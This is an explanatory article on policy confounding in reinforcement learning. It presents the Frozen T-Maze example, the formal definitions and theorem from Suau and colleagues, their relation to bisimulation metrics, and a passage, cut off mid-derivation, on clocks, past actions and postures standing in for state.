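# Policy confounding in reinforcement learning

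## What policy confounding is, shown in a simple maze

Policy confounding is a fault that can arise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a maze on a grid, and gradually adopts the ones that bring more reward. As it improves, it settles into a routine and passes through much the same situations every time. Within that routine, facts that are unrelated in general become correlated. If the agent always reaches a door at the tenth second, for example, it can predict the door from a clock as well as by looking, and it may come to act on the clock. This works until something disturbs the routine and the agent is no longer at the door at the tenth second.

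The term "policy confounding" comes from *Bad Habits*, a 2023 preprint by Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek from Delft University of Technology. A revised version appeared at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024 and won an award for scientific understanding. Other researchers had already reported agents that relied on timers, body postures or memorised sequences of actions, and had offered various explanations. Suau and colleagues proposed a single theory to cover all of these cases and introduced it with a maze.

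### The Frozen T-Maze

The agent starts at the left of a small grid, where it sees a green or purple signal. Two goal cells, one of each colour, are at the right end. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns +1, and reaching the other earns -1. Each time step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, so two wasted steps reduce it by 0.2, while reaching the wrong goal instead of the right one reduces it by 2. The agent observes its location at every step but sees the signal only in the starting cell. It can remember past observations.

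An *observation variable* is one of the features that describe the agent's situation. In this maze, the variables are the agent's location and the signal, which shows a dummy value everywhere except at the start. The *state* is a full set of values for those variables that, together with the next action, determines the reward and the chances of what comes next. The current location and signal are not enough to determine these, because an agent in a given cell may have started with either colour. Suau and colleagues therefore define the state as the full history of locations, signal readings and actions since the start.

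A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. It can be fixed or learned, and it can involve chance. One run through the maze is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. The rewards along the trajectory add up to the *return*. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, usually with later rewards discounted.

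An agent that moves at random can reach any cell after either signal, so its location doesn't indicate which goal will give the reward. A good policy therefore seems to require remembering the signal until the agent reaches the goals.

That changes once the agent has learned a short route to each goal. Suppose it always takes the upper path to the green goal after a green signal, and the lower path to the purple goal after a purple signal. From the first step onwards, its path shows which signal it saw. A policy that heads for the green goal from every cell of the upper path, whatever the signal was, now earns the same return as one that remembers the signal. The agent now needs the signal only in the starting cell, where the two paths divide.

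The agent can do without the signal only if its green and purple paths share no cells after the start. Some equally short routes do overlap, and an agent that took them would still need the signal in the shared cells. But equally short routes bring equal returns, so the rewards give the agent no reason to prefer the overlapping ones.

Suau and colleagues took agents trained in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in a version with an icy patch in the middle. An agent that reaches the upper icy cell slides two cells down, and one that reaches the lower icy cell slides two cells up. If an episode begins with a green signal, the agent moves up, heads right along the upper path, hits the ice and lands on the lower path. The green goal is still the correct one, but an agent whose policy depends only on location acts as if the signal had been purple, so it continues to the purple goal and receives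 a reward of -1. After a purple signal, the same thing happens with the paths and goals swapped. An agent that still used the signal would turn back towards the correct goal and lose only a few tenths of its return to the extra steps. In the experiment, the average return did drop on the ice.

The word "confounding" comes from statistics, where a confounder is something that influences two quantities and so makes them vary together, although neither causes the other. In the maze, the colour drawn at the start determines which goal gives the reward and, under the trained policy, which path the agent takes. The path therefore matches the rewarded goal in every undisturbed episode, but being on the upper path does not cause the green goal to give the reward. The link between colour and path exists only because of the policy, and a different policy would produce a different link or none.

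A policy's *state representation* is the part of the available information that the policy uses. The signal and location together form a representation that works everywhere in the maze, while location alone predicts perfectly but only on two paths. Policy confounding occurs when a policy's regularity makes a representation predict well while the agent follows that policy, but the same representation predicts wrongly once something outside the policy, such as the ice, sets the agent's location. The formal definition expresses this difference as an inequality.

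### Why training can drop the signal

A policy can work without the signal on its usual paths, but training will not necessarily produce such a policy. How the agent stores what it learns and the data it learns from both affect whether it does.

The simplest way to store what an agent learns is a table with a separate entry for each state. "Lower path after green" and "lower path after purple" are different entries, so learning about one doesn't change the other. But a table becomes unworkable when there are many variables, so practical systems use *function approximation*. A neural network takes the observation variables as inputs and computes the policy's action probabilities, or a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a state. The network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so it treats many states alike, which it can do by giving some input variable no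 influence on the output. This is usually helpful, because many variables are irrelevant. But the network may also stop using a variable that has become redundant in the training data, even if the task still depends on it.

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that acts in the environment to produce the data. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes it from the target policy, which is the one being trained. The two can differ, since the data may come from earlier trials, from copies of the agent running in parallel with different parameters, or from human demonstrations.

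*On-policy* methods learn only from data that the current policy has gathered. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent fills a "rollout buffer" with a fixed number of steps and each update uses only these new data. Late in training in the maze, every new episode with a green signal follows the upper path and every one with a purple signal follows the lower. After the first step, the signal in these data adds no information beyond the agent's location. Ignoring the signal from then on no longer causes errors, so training no longer corrects a network that does so.

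*Off-policy* methods can also learn from data that other or earlier policies gathered. They typically draw their training samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that such a buffer holds data from many policies, because the policy keeps changing during training. In the maze, a large buffer still contains early episodes in which an agent with a green signal took the lower path by mistake. Those episodes contradict the rule "lower path, therefore purple", so the signal remains useful. A standard buffer discards its oldest contents first, so a small one soon loses these episodes and holds only those in which the agent follows its recent routine.

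For this reason, Suau and colleagues expect on-policy methods to be more prone to policy confounding. In their grid worlds, the on-policy method they tried was the one that failed away from its usual paths, although the off-policy method also got worse when its buffer was small. They expect the problem mainly at the end of training, when the agent has settled on one policy and repeatedly sees the same few trajectories. Earlier, while the agent is still exploring, the data are too varied for a coincidence of this kind to persist.

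### Unfamiliar paths in a familiar environment

The agent on the ice lacks what Suau and colleagues call *out-of-trajectory generalization*, the ability to act correctly on paths that are possible in the training environment but that the trained policy seldom takes. They explain it with the example of an office robot, which Suau (2025) uses again in *Breaking Habits*.

The robot has learned to run two errands from the office. It either fetches coffee from the coffee machine or makes copies in the printer room and brings them back. It can reach the coffee machine through a direct corridor or by a longer route through the printer room. Because the corridor is shorter, the robot practically never enters the printer room when someone has asked for coffee. Later, an obstacle blocks the corridor. The robot, sent for coffee, takes the longer route and returns with copies. During training, it had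 almost always been in the printer room because someone had ordered copies, so its policy came to depend on the room and ignore the order.

The more general problem is *out-of-distribution generalization*, which covers any situation that differs from those in the training data. Reinforcement learning researchers who study it mostly change the environment's rewards, its appearance or how it responds to actions. Suau and colleagues give two examples from the office. The robot might meet a wet floor, which it has never driven on, or be asked for a glass of water, which it has never fetched. Failure in either case would be unsurprising, because training offered no chance to learn the right behaviour. The printer room is different because the robot has already encountered the room and learned to fetch coffee, and the route through the room to the machine was always open.

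The two problems are harder to separate than they seem, because an obstacle in the corridor and a patch of ice both change the environment. Suau and colleagues concede this about the corridor, but argue that the change only forces the agent onto another path that was already available. This argument holds up fairly well in the maze, where an agent on ordinary floor could choose to move down two cells and reach the same place. They add that such alternative paths are also probable in the original environment. That is true while an agent is still exploring, but hardly true once it has settled on its route.

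The agent's moves on the icy cells have effects they never had in training, so the ice itself might account for part of the drop in return. But the agent chooses the wrong goal later, in ordinary cells that work just as they did in training, and policy confounding explains this part of the failure.

### Correlations that come with the task

Researchers knew that agents could rely on misleading cues before anyone described policy confounding. In most well-known cases, though, the cue is misleading because of how someone designed the training tasks.

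The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a platform game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents mostly ran past it to the end. In a recent case involving language models, *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached irrelevant tags to factual training questions that call for a web search. Attaching the same tags to mathematics problems then raised the rate of needless searches by up to 39.2 percentage points, though the data were artificial and each condition had only one training run.

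Suau and colleagues describe the cues in the work of Langosco and colleagues as intentionally introduced. This is a little unfair in the case of the coin game, since *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) notes that the game puts the coin at the far right by default. But the distinction depends on whether the correlation would survive a change of policy, not on intent. The coin stays at the right-hand end of every level even if the agent presses buttons at random, because the correlation is a property of the levels. In the Frozen T-Maze, however, the agent's location stops predicting the signal once the agent moves at random.

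The two kinds also differ in what a designer can do about them. In the coin game, the designer can change the levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The maze contains no misleading cue to remove before training, because either signal can come up and nothing in the grid ties a colour to a path. The agent creates that link itself, and it appears only in the trajectories the agent produces once its policy has settled.

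## The theory: when a policy makes necessary information redundant

The inequality that defines policy confounding compares two predictions an agent could make from the same partial information. Before stating it exactly, Suau and colleagues define what it means to leave variables out of a state and when doing so is harmless. The T-Maze without ice illustrates each step.

### States and representations

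The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at time step $t$, it receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, and $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that state $s_{t+1}$ comes next. "Markov" means that, given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the reward and the probability of each next state don't depend on anything that happened before $s_t$.

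The process is *factored* if each state is a combination of values of observation variables $F = \{F^1, \ldots, F^{|F|}\}$. In the T-Maze, let $L_t$ be the agent's location at step $t$, $X_t$ the signal reading and $A_t$ the action, with small letters for their values. The state is the history

$$s_t = \langle l_0, x_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, l_t, x_t \rangle.$$

Another variable, $G$, is the colour of the goal that gives the reward. It stays hidden, and the agent learns it only from the first signal reading, $X_0$.

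A *state representation* is a function $\Phi$ that keeps a subset of the variables, $\bar{F} \subseteq F$, and discards the rest. States that agree on the kept variables then look the same. All the states that look like $s$ form its *equivalence class*:

$$\{s\}^{\Phi} = \{s' \in \mathcal{S} : \Phi(s') = \Phi(s)\}.$$

If $\Phi$ keeps only the current location, the class for the green goal contains every history that ends on the green goal, including those that began with a purple signal. A representation may keep different variables in different states, so it can keep the signal in the starting cell and drop it afterwards.

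### The variables that the task requires

Write $z = \Phi(s)$ for what a representation keeps of a state $s$, and $z'$ for what it may keep of the next state. The representation is *Markov* if, for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every $z'$,

$$R(s, a) = R(z, a)$$

$$\text{and} \quad \sum_{v \,:\, \Phi(v) = z'} T(v \mid s, a) = \Pr(z' \mid z, a).$$

The upper line requires states that look the same to give the same reward for the same action. The lower line requires them to have the same probability of leading to each $z'$, summed over all next states $v$ that share it. An agent with a Markov representation loses nothing by ignoring the other variables, because whatever policy it follows, its expected return from a given start is the same as with the full state.

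Location alone is not Markov in the T-Maze. It meets the transition condition, because the agent's cell and its move determine the next cell. But it fails the reward condition, because the green goal gives +1 after a green signal and -1 after a purple one. Signal and location together, $\langle x_0, l_t \rangle$, meet both conditions.

The signal affects the reward only at the goals, but the transition condition requires a Markov representation to include it throughout the maze. In the cell before the green goal, the agent must predict a next representation that includes the signal, and it cannot do so from its location alone. The same argument applies to each earlier cell, back to the start. This requirement formalizes the agent's need to remember the signal.

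A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any of its variables makes it no longer Markov. The combination $\langle x_0, x_t, l_t \rangle$ is Markov but not minimal, because it stays Markov without the current signal reading $x_t$. A variable is *superfluous* if it appears in no minimal representation. Suau and colleagues call $\langle x_0, l_t \rangle$ the only minimal representation of the maze and count every other variable in the history as superfluous.

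The definition doesn't quite give that result. Moves in the ordinary maze have fixed effects, so the previous location and the previous action together determine the current location. Those two variables and the signal therefore form another minimal Markov representation, so past actions are not strictly superfluous. The signal still belongs to every minimal representation, because no other variable reveals the rewarded colour when the agent can act in any way.

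### The variables that a policy requires

An agent that has settled on a policy $\pi$ visits only some of the states. Let $\mathcal{S}^{\pi}$ be the set of states it visits. A representation $\Phi^{\pi}$ is *π-Markov* if the two conditions hold within that set and for the actions that $\pi$ sometimes takes there:

$$R(s, a) = R^{\pi}(z, a)$$

$$\text{and} \quad \sum_{v \in \mathcal{S}^{\pi} \,:\, \Phi^{\pi}(v) = z'} T(v \mid s, a) = \Pr{}^{\pi}(z' \mid z, a)$$

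$$\text{for all } s \in \mathcal{S}^{\pi} \text{ and all } a \text{ with } \pi(a \mid s) > 0.$$

Here $z = \Phi^{\pi}(s)$, and the $\pi$ on the other symbols means that only states visited under $\pi$ count. A π-Markov representation is *π-minimal* if removing any of its variables would make it no longer π-Markov.

Suppose $\pi$ is the optimal policy with a separate path for each signal. All visited histories that end on the green goal began with a green signal, so they all earn +1. Location alone now meets the reward condition as well as the transition condition, and from $t = 1$ onward it is a π-minimal representation.

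*Proposition 1* generalises this. For every policy and every minimal representation with variables $\bar{F}^{*}$, there is a π-Markov representation whose variables satisfy $\bar{F}^{\pi} \subseteq \bar{F}^{*}$, and in some cases, such as the T-Maze, it has strictly fewer. The inclusion holds because a minimal representation meets the conditions for all states and actions, including those that occur under $\pi$. The proof uses a lemma that if one policy takes only actions that another also takes in the same states, the first visits no additional states and requires no additional variables. So as training removes actions from an agent's routine, the information needed to predict its experience can shrink but cannot grow.

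Both good and bad policies can make variables redundant even though the task requires them. Under a bad policy that never leaves the starting cell, the agent gets the same reward at every step and can predict everything without any variables, so its π-minimal representation is the empty set. But the T-Maze policy that makes the signal redundant is optimal. Suau and colleagues argue that optimal policies are especially likely to make variables redundant, above all in tasks where past actions strongly influence later states.

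These conditions test whether a representation is enough to predict what follows a given action, not whether it is enough to choose the action. In the starting cell, location alone satisfies them because the next cell follows once the agent has moved up or down, but the agent still needs the signal to decide which way to move. Similarly, when optimal routes share cells, location still predicts every reward and transition but is not enough to choose the move at the cell where the routes part. For an agent to act on a π-Markov representation, the actions of $\pi$ must depend only on the variables in it. The two separate paths in the maze satisfy this after the first step.

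### Intervention and the definition of policy confounding

In his doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Suau (2024) explains confounding with a textbook example. Schoolchildren with larger feet tend to read better, because older children have larger feet and read better. Seeing that a child has large feet is therefore a reason to expect good reading, but enlarging a child's feet would not improve their reading. The *do-operator*, from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, marks this difference. A prediction given $x$ applies when someone observes the value $x$, while a prediction given $\mathrm{do}(x)$ applies when something outside the system sets that value.

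A policy $\pi$ *confounds* a representation $\Phi$ if, for some values $z$ and $z'$ of $\Phi$ and some action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(z, a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(z), a)$$

$$\text{or} \quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(z' \mid z, a) \neq \Pr{}^{\pi}(z' \mid \mathrm{do}(z), a).$$

The left-hand sides are predictions from what the agent sees while it follows $\pi$. For the right-hand sides, Suau and colleagues set the representation's variables to the same values and allow every state compatible with them, including states that $\pi$ never visits.

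At the green goal, with location as the representation and $\pi^{*}$ as the optimal policy, the two rewards are

$$R^{\pi^{*}}(L_8 = \text{green goal}) = +1, \qquad R^{\pi^{*}}(\mathrm{do}(L_8 = \text{green goal})) = \pm 1.$$

An agent following the optimal policy reaches the green goal only if it has seen a green signal. If an intervention places the agent there instead, it may have seen either signal, so the reward may be +1 or -1. The optimal policy therefore confounds location. It does not confound signal and location together, because setting both determines the reward.

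The expression $\pm 1$ stands for two values, so Suau's thesis makes the comparison precise by defining the reward of a representation as the set of rewards in its equivalence class. The inequality is then between $\{+1\}$ and $\{+1, -1\}$.

An average is more useful for policies that only nearly always take the same path. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau weights each state in a class by how often the policy visits it:

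$$P^{\pi}(s \mid z) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\sum_{v \,:\, \Phi(v) = z} d^{\pi}(v)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. Suppose that one in a hundred arrivals at the green goal follows a purple signal. The average reward there is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. If something placed the agent on the green goal regardless of the signal, and both signals were equally likely, the average would be 0.

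A neural network that outputs action probabilities usually gives every action at least a tiny probability. Such a policy can visit every reachable state, so location alone is never exactly π-Markov. But as the policy settles, wrong arrivals become rarer and count for less in the weighted average, so the error from ignoring the signal on the agent's usual paths approaches zero.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

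*Theorem 1* connects missing variables to confounding. Let $\Phi^{*}$ be a minimal representation with variables $\bar{F}^{*}$. If, for some policy $\pi$, there is a π-Markov representation $\Phi^{\pi}$ whose variables are a proper subset, $\bar{F}^{\pi} \subset \bar{F}^{*}$, then $\pi$ confounds $\Phi^{\pi}$. Suau and colleagues prove it by contradiction:

1. Assume that $\bar{F}^{\pi} \subset \bar{F}^{*}$ but that $\pi$ does not confound $\Phi^{\pi}$. Then observation and intervention give the same rewards and the same transition probabilities, for all states and actions.

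2. The intervention allows every state $s$ in the class with $\Phi^{\pi}(s) = z$. The two rewards can agree only if all of these states give the same one, so $R^{\pi}(z, a) = R(s, a)$ for every $s$ in the class. This is the reward condition for a Markov representation.

3. In the same way, every state in the class must have the same chance of leading to each next representation. That chance is the sum of $T(v \mid s, a)$ over all next states $v$ that look alike. This is the transition condition.

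4. $\Phi^{\pi}$ is therefore Markov for all states, including those that $\pi$ never visits. But $\Phi^{*}$ is minimal, so no proper subset of its variables gives a Markov representation. The assumption is false, and $\pi$ confounds $\Phi^{\pi}$.

The subset condition covers representations that lack a necessary variable, such as the signal. A representation can also go wrong by including a superfluous variable, one that the task never requires. *Proposition 2* establishes that for some policies, a π-minimal representation does this. In symbols, $\bar{F}^{\pi *} \setminus \{\bar{F}^{*}\}_{\cup \Phi^{*}} \neq \emptyset$, where the subtracted set contains the variables of all minimal representations. In the example, every episode runs identically, so a clock can replace the agent's location.

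A clock is not a subset of location, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it, but most of the proof does. Steps 2 and 3 assume only that a representation is free of confounding, and they show that it must then be Markov. A clock on its own is not Markov, so the policy confounds it too. Suau later states this broader conclusion and calls Markov representations "causal state representations".

The proof doesn't address a policy that walks back and forth near the start and never reaches a goal. Location is π-Markov under this policy and lacks the signal, so the theorem should apply. But in the cells the agent visits, the rewards and next cells are the same after either signal. The signal matters only on the goals, where the policy provides no prediction to compare with the intervention. Whether the theorem holds here depends on how one treats the missing prediction. The problem doesn't arise for the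 optimal policy, which reaches both goals.

### The causal graph of the T-Maze

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it influences directly. In the T-Maze, the hidden colour $G$ has one arrow to the signal $X_0$ and another to the final reward $R_8$. Each location and each action has an arrow to the next location, and the final location $L_8$ has an arrow to $R_8$. If the agent acts at random, no arrow leads to any action. Under the optimal policy, an arrow runs from the signal $X_0$ to the first action $A_0$, and later actions depend on the agent's location.

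The added arrow from signal to first action completes a second connection between final location and reward:

$$L_8 \leftarrow \cdots \leftarrow L_1 \leftarrow A_0 \leftarrow X_0 \leftarrow G \rightarrow R_8.$$

This is a *back-door path*, a connection that starts with an arrow into the supposed cause, here the location. Because of this path, the location carries information about the rewarded colour without influencing it. Knowing $X_0$ blocks the path, because once the signal is known, the agent's route gives no further information about $G$. The reward predicted from signal and location together is therefore the same under every policy, while the reward predicted from location alone depends on how the policy links signal to route.

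In another chapter of the thesis, Suau proves a related result for simulators that model only part of a large system, such as one crossing in a city's traffic. A separate predictor uses the crossing's history to estimate how the rest of the city affects the crossing. If the predictor's inputs block every path between that outside influence and the remaining history, the correct prediction is the same for all policies that depend only on local history. Otherwise, the predictor may learn correlations that disappear when the traffic lights follow a new policy.

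The ice in the maze is harsher than the intervention in the definition. The intervention would place the agent on a path regardless of the signal, so an agent that went by location alone would reach the right goal about half the time if the signals were equally likely. The ice reverses the correlation between signal and location, so the same agent reaches the wrong goal every time.

### Whether the policy is the confounder

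Suau and colleagues describe the policy as the confounder. Their general graph has a node for the policy, with arrows to the current and the next observation variables. But a confounder has to vary to produce a correlation. Age, for example, explains the link between children's foot size and reading ability only if the children differ in age. A fixed policy is the same in every episode, so it can't produce a correlation this way.

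In data from one policy, the policy is constant, and the rewarded colour $G$ is the variable that varies and affects both sides. The back-door path exists only because the policy adds the arrow from signal to action, so "policy-induced confounding" would be a more exact name. A policy can be a confounder in the strict sense when the data mix several policies, but mixing them also weakens the effect in the maze.

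The agent that never leaves the starting cell fits the name even less well. Its π-minimal representation is empty, so an intervention in Pearl's sense has nothing to set and changes no prediction. Its location never varies, so it correlates with nothing. The definition still applies, because every state in the maze is compatible with an empty representation and those states give different rewards. The formal term therefore covers both variables that become correlated along the agent's path and variables that never change along it. An agent that ignores the missing variable can fail off the path in either case, but only the first case involves confounding in the usual sense.

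### Bisimulation and its policy-relative version

The definitions of Markov and π-Markov representations build on research on *state abstraction*, which studies when an agent can treat different states as one. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the hope of replacing a large decision process with an "essentially equivalent" smaller one whose solutions would also apply to the original.

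The strict criterion for merging states is *bisimulation*, which *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) presents as a form of behavioural similarity. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. A Markov representation must meet the same conditions, but it can merge states only by dropping variables, whereas bisimulation can merge any states that behave alike.

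A tiny change in one reward is enough to stop two states being bisimilar, so researchers often use a distance between states that is zero when they are bisimilar and grows as their behaviour diverges. According to *MICo* (2021), this distance gives good guarantees for merging states because it is so strict, but it takes a lot of computation and may be a poor guide to how similarly two states behave under an arbitrary policy.

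Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a version tied to one policy. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) explains the motive. The original distance between two states depends on the action for which they differ most, which is hard to find when there are many actions and makes the states seem less alike than they may be in practice. Castro's version compares what happens on average when the agent follows the policy. As *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, two states can then count as equivalent even though individual actions have different effects in them, if the policy balances those differences. The distance $d^{\pi}$ also limits how far the policy's expected returns $V^{\pi}$ from two states can differ:

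$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s')| \leq d^{\pi}(s, s').$$

Castro merges states by their behaviour under one policy because this makes comparing states practical in large problems. Suau and colleagues liken this approach to their π-Markov representations and warn that it may harm out-of-trajectory generalization.

The two ideas are less alike than this suggests. Castro's version ignores actions the policy doesn't take, but it still compares all states, including those the policy never visits. Suppose a policy heads for the green goal from every cell of the upper path. From any such cell, it earns +1 if the signal was green and -1 if it was purple. The expected returns differ by 2 before discounting, so the inequality forces a large distance between the green-signal and purple-signal states, and an exact calculation would keep the signal.

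The warning matters more when an agent estimates the distance from experience. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* describes Castro's method for learning the distance from replay-buffer samples. If the buffer contains no episode in which the agent was on the upper path after a purple signal, the method can't compare the two states and can end up merging them.

### Existence and learning

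None of these definitions refers to a learning algorithm. They establish that a representation without the signal can exist and that a policy based on it can earn the full return during training. Suau and colleagues connect this to learning through the usual training objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P^{b}(\tau)}[G(\tau)],$$

where $G(\tau)$ is here the return of trajectory $\tau$, and $P^{b}(\tau)$ is its probability under the behaviour policy $b$. A trajectory that $b$ never produces has no effect on this average. This is why keeping the signal earns no more than dropping it once the agent has settled on its two paths.

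Because the scores are equal, the agent has no incentive either to keep the signal or to drop it. A network that already uses the signal correctly could go on doing so without reducing its return. Whether it does must depend on something else, such as the network's design, its initial weights or the way later updates overwrite what it learned earlier. Suau and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on many copies of the same trajectories may "forget" that a variable once mattered. This hypothesis about neural networks doesn't follow from the theorem, so only experiments can establish whether trained agents lose the signal.

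## How clocks, postures and past actions come to stand in for the state

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent stops using a variable that the task requires. An agent can also replace the variables that matter with one that the task doesn't require, such as a clock. This can happen when its episodes are so regular that the step number determines everything else.

### Why the step number identifies the state

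Suppose that every episode starts in the same state $s_0$, that each action has a fixed effect, and that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi(s)$ be the action that the policy chooses there. Each step then applies the same function $g$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)) = g(s_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_t = g^t(s_0),$$

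where $g^t$ means applying $g$ a total of $t$ times. The only thing on the right that can vary is $t$. Anyone who knows the step number therefore knows the state, and with it the action, the reward and the next state.

Any feature that takes a different value at each step, such as an on-screen countdown or the position of a drifting cloud, identifies the step and therefore the state. Suau and colleagues use this argument to prove that a π-minimal representation can contain a superfluous variable (Proposition 2). The feature can even repeat a value, as long as the same things follow each time.

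With several start states, $s_t = g^t(s_0)$ still holds, but the agent could be in as many different states at a given step as there are starts. Halfway through the T-Maze, for example, it could be on either path, and the clock and the first action together determine its state. If the routes from different starts reach the same state at the same step, the clock alone determines the state from then on.

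More varied starting states make the clock less informative about the current state. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) reported a related effect in simulated control tasks. The standard training setup produced "trajectory-centric" policies, while more diverse starting states produced policies that could recover from large disturbances.

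If the transitions or the policy are random, the time step determines only a probability distribution over states, $P^{\pi}(s \mid t)$. The clock still predicts the state well if one state is far more likely than the others. But chance events tend to accumulate during an episode, so the clock usually becomes less reliable.

### Watch the Time

Suau and colleagues illustrate the argument with a grid world called Watch the Time, inspired by reports of agents that used on-screen timers. The agent must travel from a start cell to a goal cell, which gives a reward of +1. Stepping on a pink cell incurs a penalty of 0.1. The agent observes its location and the current time step.

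The result of a move depends only on the cell where the agent makes it, so it is the same at step 3 as at step 30. But once the agent has settled on a route, it is always in the same cell at step 3, so a policy can choose the best action from the clock alone.

The clock also meets the definition of policy confounding. If the best route takes ten steps, the rewards are

$$R^{\pi^{*}}(t = 10) = +1, \qquad R^{\pi^{*}}(\mathrm{do}(t = 10)) \in \{+1, 0, -0.1\}.$$

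Under the optimal policy, the agent always reaches the goal at step 10. The intervention fixes only the step number, so the agent might be on the goal, an ordinary cell or a pink cell.

Suau and colleagues did not train agents on this grid, so the example doesn't show whether an agent would come to rely on the clock. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) had already noted that an optimal policy can rely on time alone if the start is fixed and transitions are not random. They suggested that such policies can be easier to learn, and presented this as a possible benefit of letting agents observe the time.

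### What one lost step does

A policy that uses only the clock is an *open-loop policy*, a fixed sequence of actions carried out without regard to observations. Suppose the sequence has 20 moves, and each move has an independent 5% chance of a slip that leaves the agent where it is. The probability that the agent stays aligned with the plan throughout is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

The agent makes its first move in the right cell, its second with probability 0.95, its third with probability $0.95^2$, and so on. The expected number of moves that it makes in the right cell is therefore

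$$\sum_{t=0}^{19} 0.95^t = \frac{1 - 0.95^{20}}{0.05} \approx 12.8.$$

Because the agent's later actions don't depend on its position, a single failed move leaves it one step behind the plan for the rest of the episode. Suppose the route is three moves right and then three moves down. If the second move fails, the agent still turns on schedule, one cell short of the corner. It then travels down the wrong column and finishes one cell to the left of the goal.

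A policy that uses location would move right once more, turn at the corner and arrive one step late. On a 20-move route with the same chance of slipping, it would take $20 / 0.95 \approx 21.1$ steps on average.

The 0.36 is the chance of perfect alignment, but a policy can sometimes succeed without it. In a straight corridor, a policy that keeps moving right will reach the end despite any number of slips. Repetitive movements can also tolerate delays. Walking repeats the same cycle, so a delay shifts the rhythm but needn't send a robot to the wrong place. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes robots that move using oscillators, which generate rhythmic joint movements without observing the surroundings. The method works despite high sensor noise and has been used successfully on a real robot.

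A delay can be much more damaging in tasks that require counting. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to pick up and place a cube a set number of times and then press a button. The robot had learned from demonstrations with a steady pace, in which elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy. Its memory held time-stamped images sampled evenly over the episode.

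Two five-second pauses, during which nothing in the scene changed, reduced the robot's successes from 47 to 16 out of 50. Nearly all the failures were early button presses. Performance recovered when Zhang and An kept the pauses out of the robot's memory, so the interruption itself was not the cause. They also changed the time stamps without adding pauses, and found that a clock running at 1.5 times normal speed led to early presses, while one running at half speed led to extra repetitions.

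This last test changed only the clock, so it is strong evidence that the robot judged its progress by time. But the regular pace came from the demonstrations, not the robot's own policy, so this is closely related to policy confounding but not a direct example of it.

A policy trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses, because images from the pauses took up space in its memory. An agent can therefore track time without a clock input.

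### Past actions

If the start is fixed and each action has a fixed effect, the full list of past actions also determines the state:

$$s_t = f(\ldots f(f(s_0, a_0), a_1) \ldots, a_{t-1}).$$

This argument holds for any policy, unlike the one for the clock. Replaying the actions from $s_0$ leads to the same state however the agent chose them. A complete record of the actions is therefore a Markov representation, and no policy can confound it.

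Memorised action sequences can score well in Atari games. In a deterministic game, the actions cause the states that follow, but Suau and colleagues describe the correlation between past actions and states as spurious, with the policy as its confounder. A memorised sequence fails if the starting state or the effects of actions change, but policy confounding doesn't explain this fragility.

The policy matters when the agent's record of its past actions is incomplete. An agent that remembers only its last three actions might use "right, right, down" to recognise a particular corner. This works if the pattern occurs only once on its usual route, but if the agent wandered, it could produce the same pattern almost anywhere.

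The policy also matters when part of the starting state varies. In the T-Maze, the full list of past actions determines the agent's location under any policy, but the rewarded colour can be inferred from those actions only under the trained policy.

A record of actions contains "right" even if the agent slipped and didn't move, so an agent that works out its location from the record makes the same mistake as one that uses a clock.

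### Posture

In a repeated movement such as running, posture indicates the phase, or how far through the cycle the body is. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) calculates phase from the angle and velocity of one dominant joint. The angle alone could be ambiguous, since a leg passes through the same angle swinging forward and back, but the velocity distinguishes the two. The agent can't tell from posture how many strides the body has taken, but it doesn't need to if all strides are alike.

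Posture differs from a clock because it also affects what happens next. A bent knee can push the body upwards, for example, while a straight one can't. Let $q$ be the posture and $w$ the rest of the state, such as the body's location. If a policy chooses its actions from posture alone, then

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(q' \mid q, a) = \sum_{w} P^{\pi}(w \mid q) \, \Pr(q' \mid q, w, a).$$

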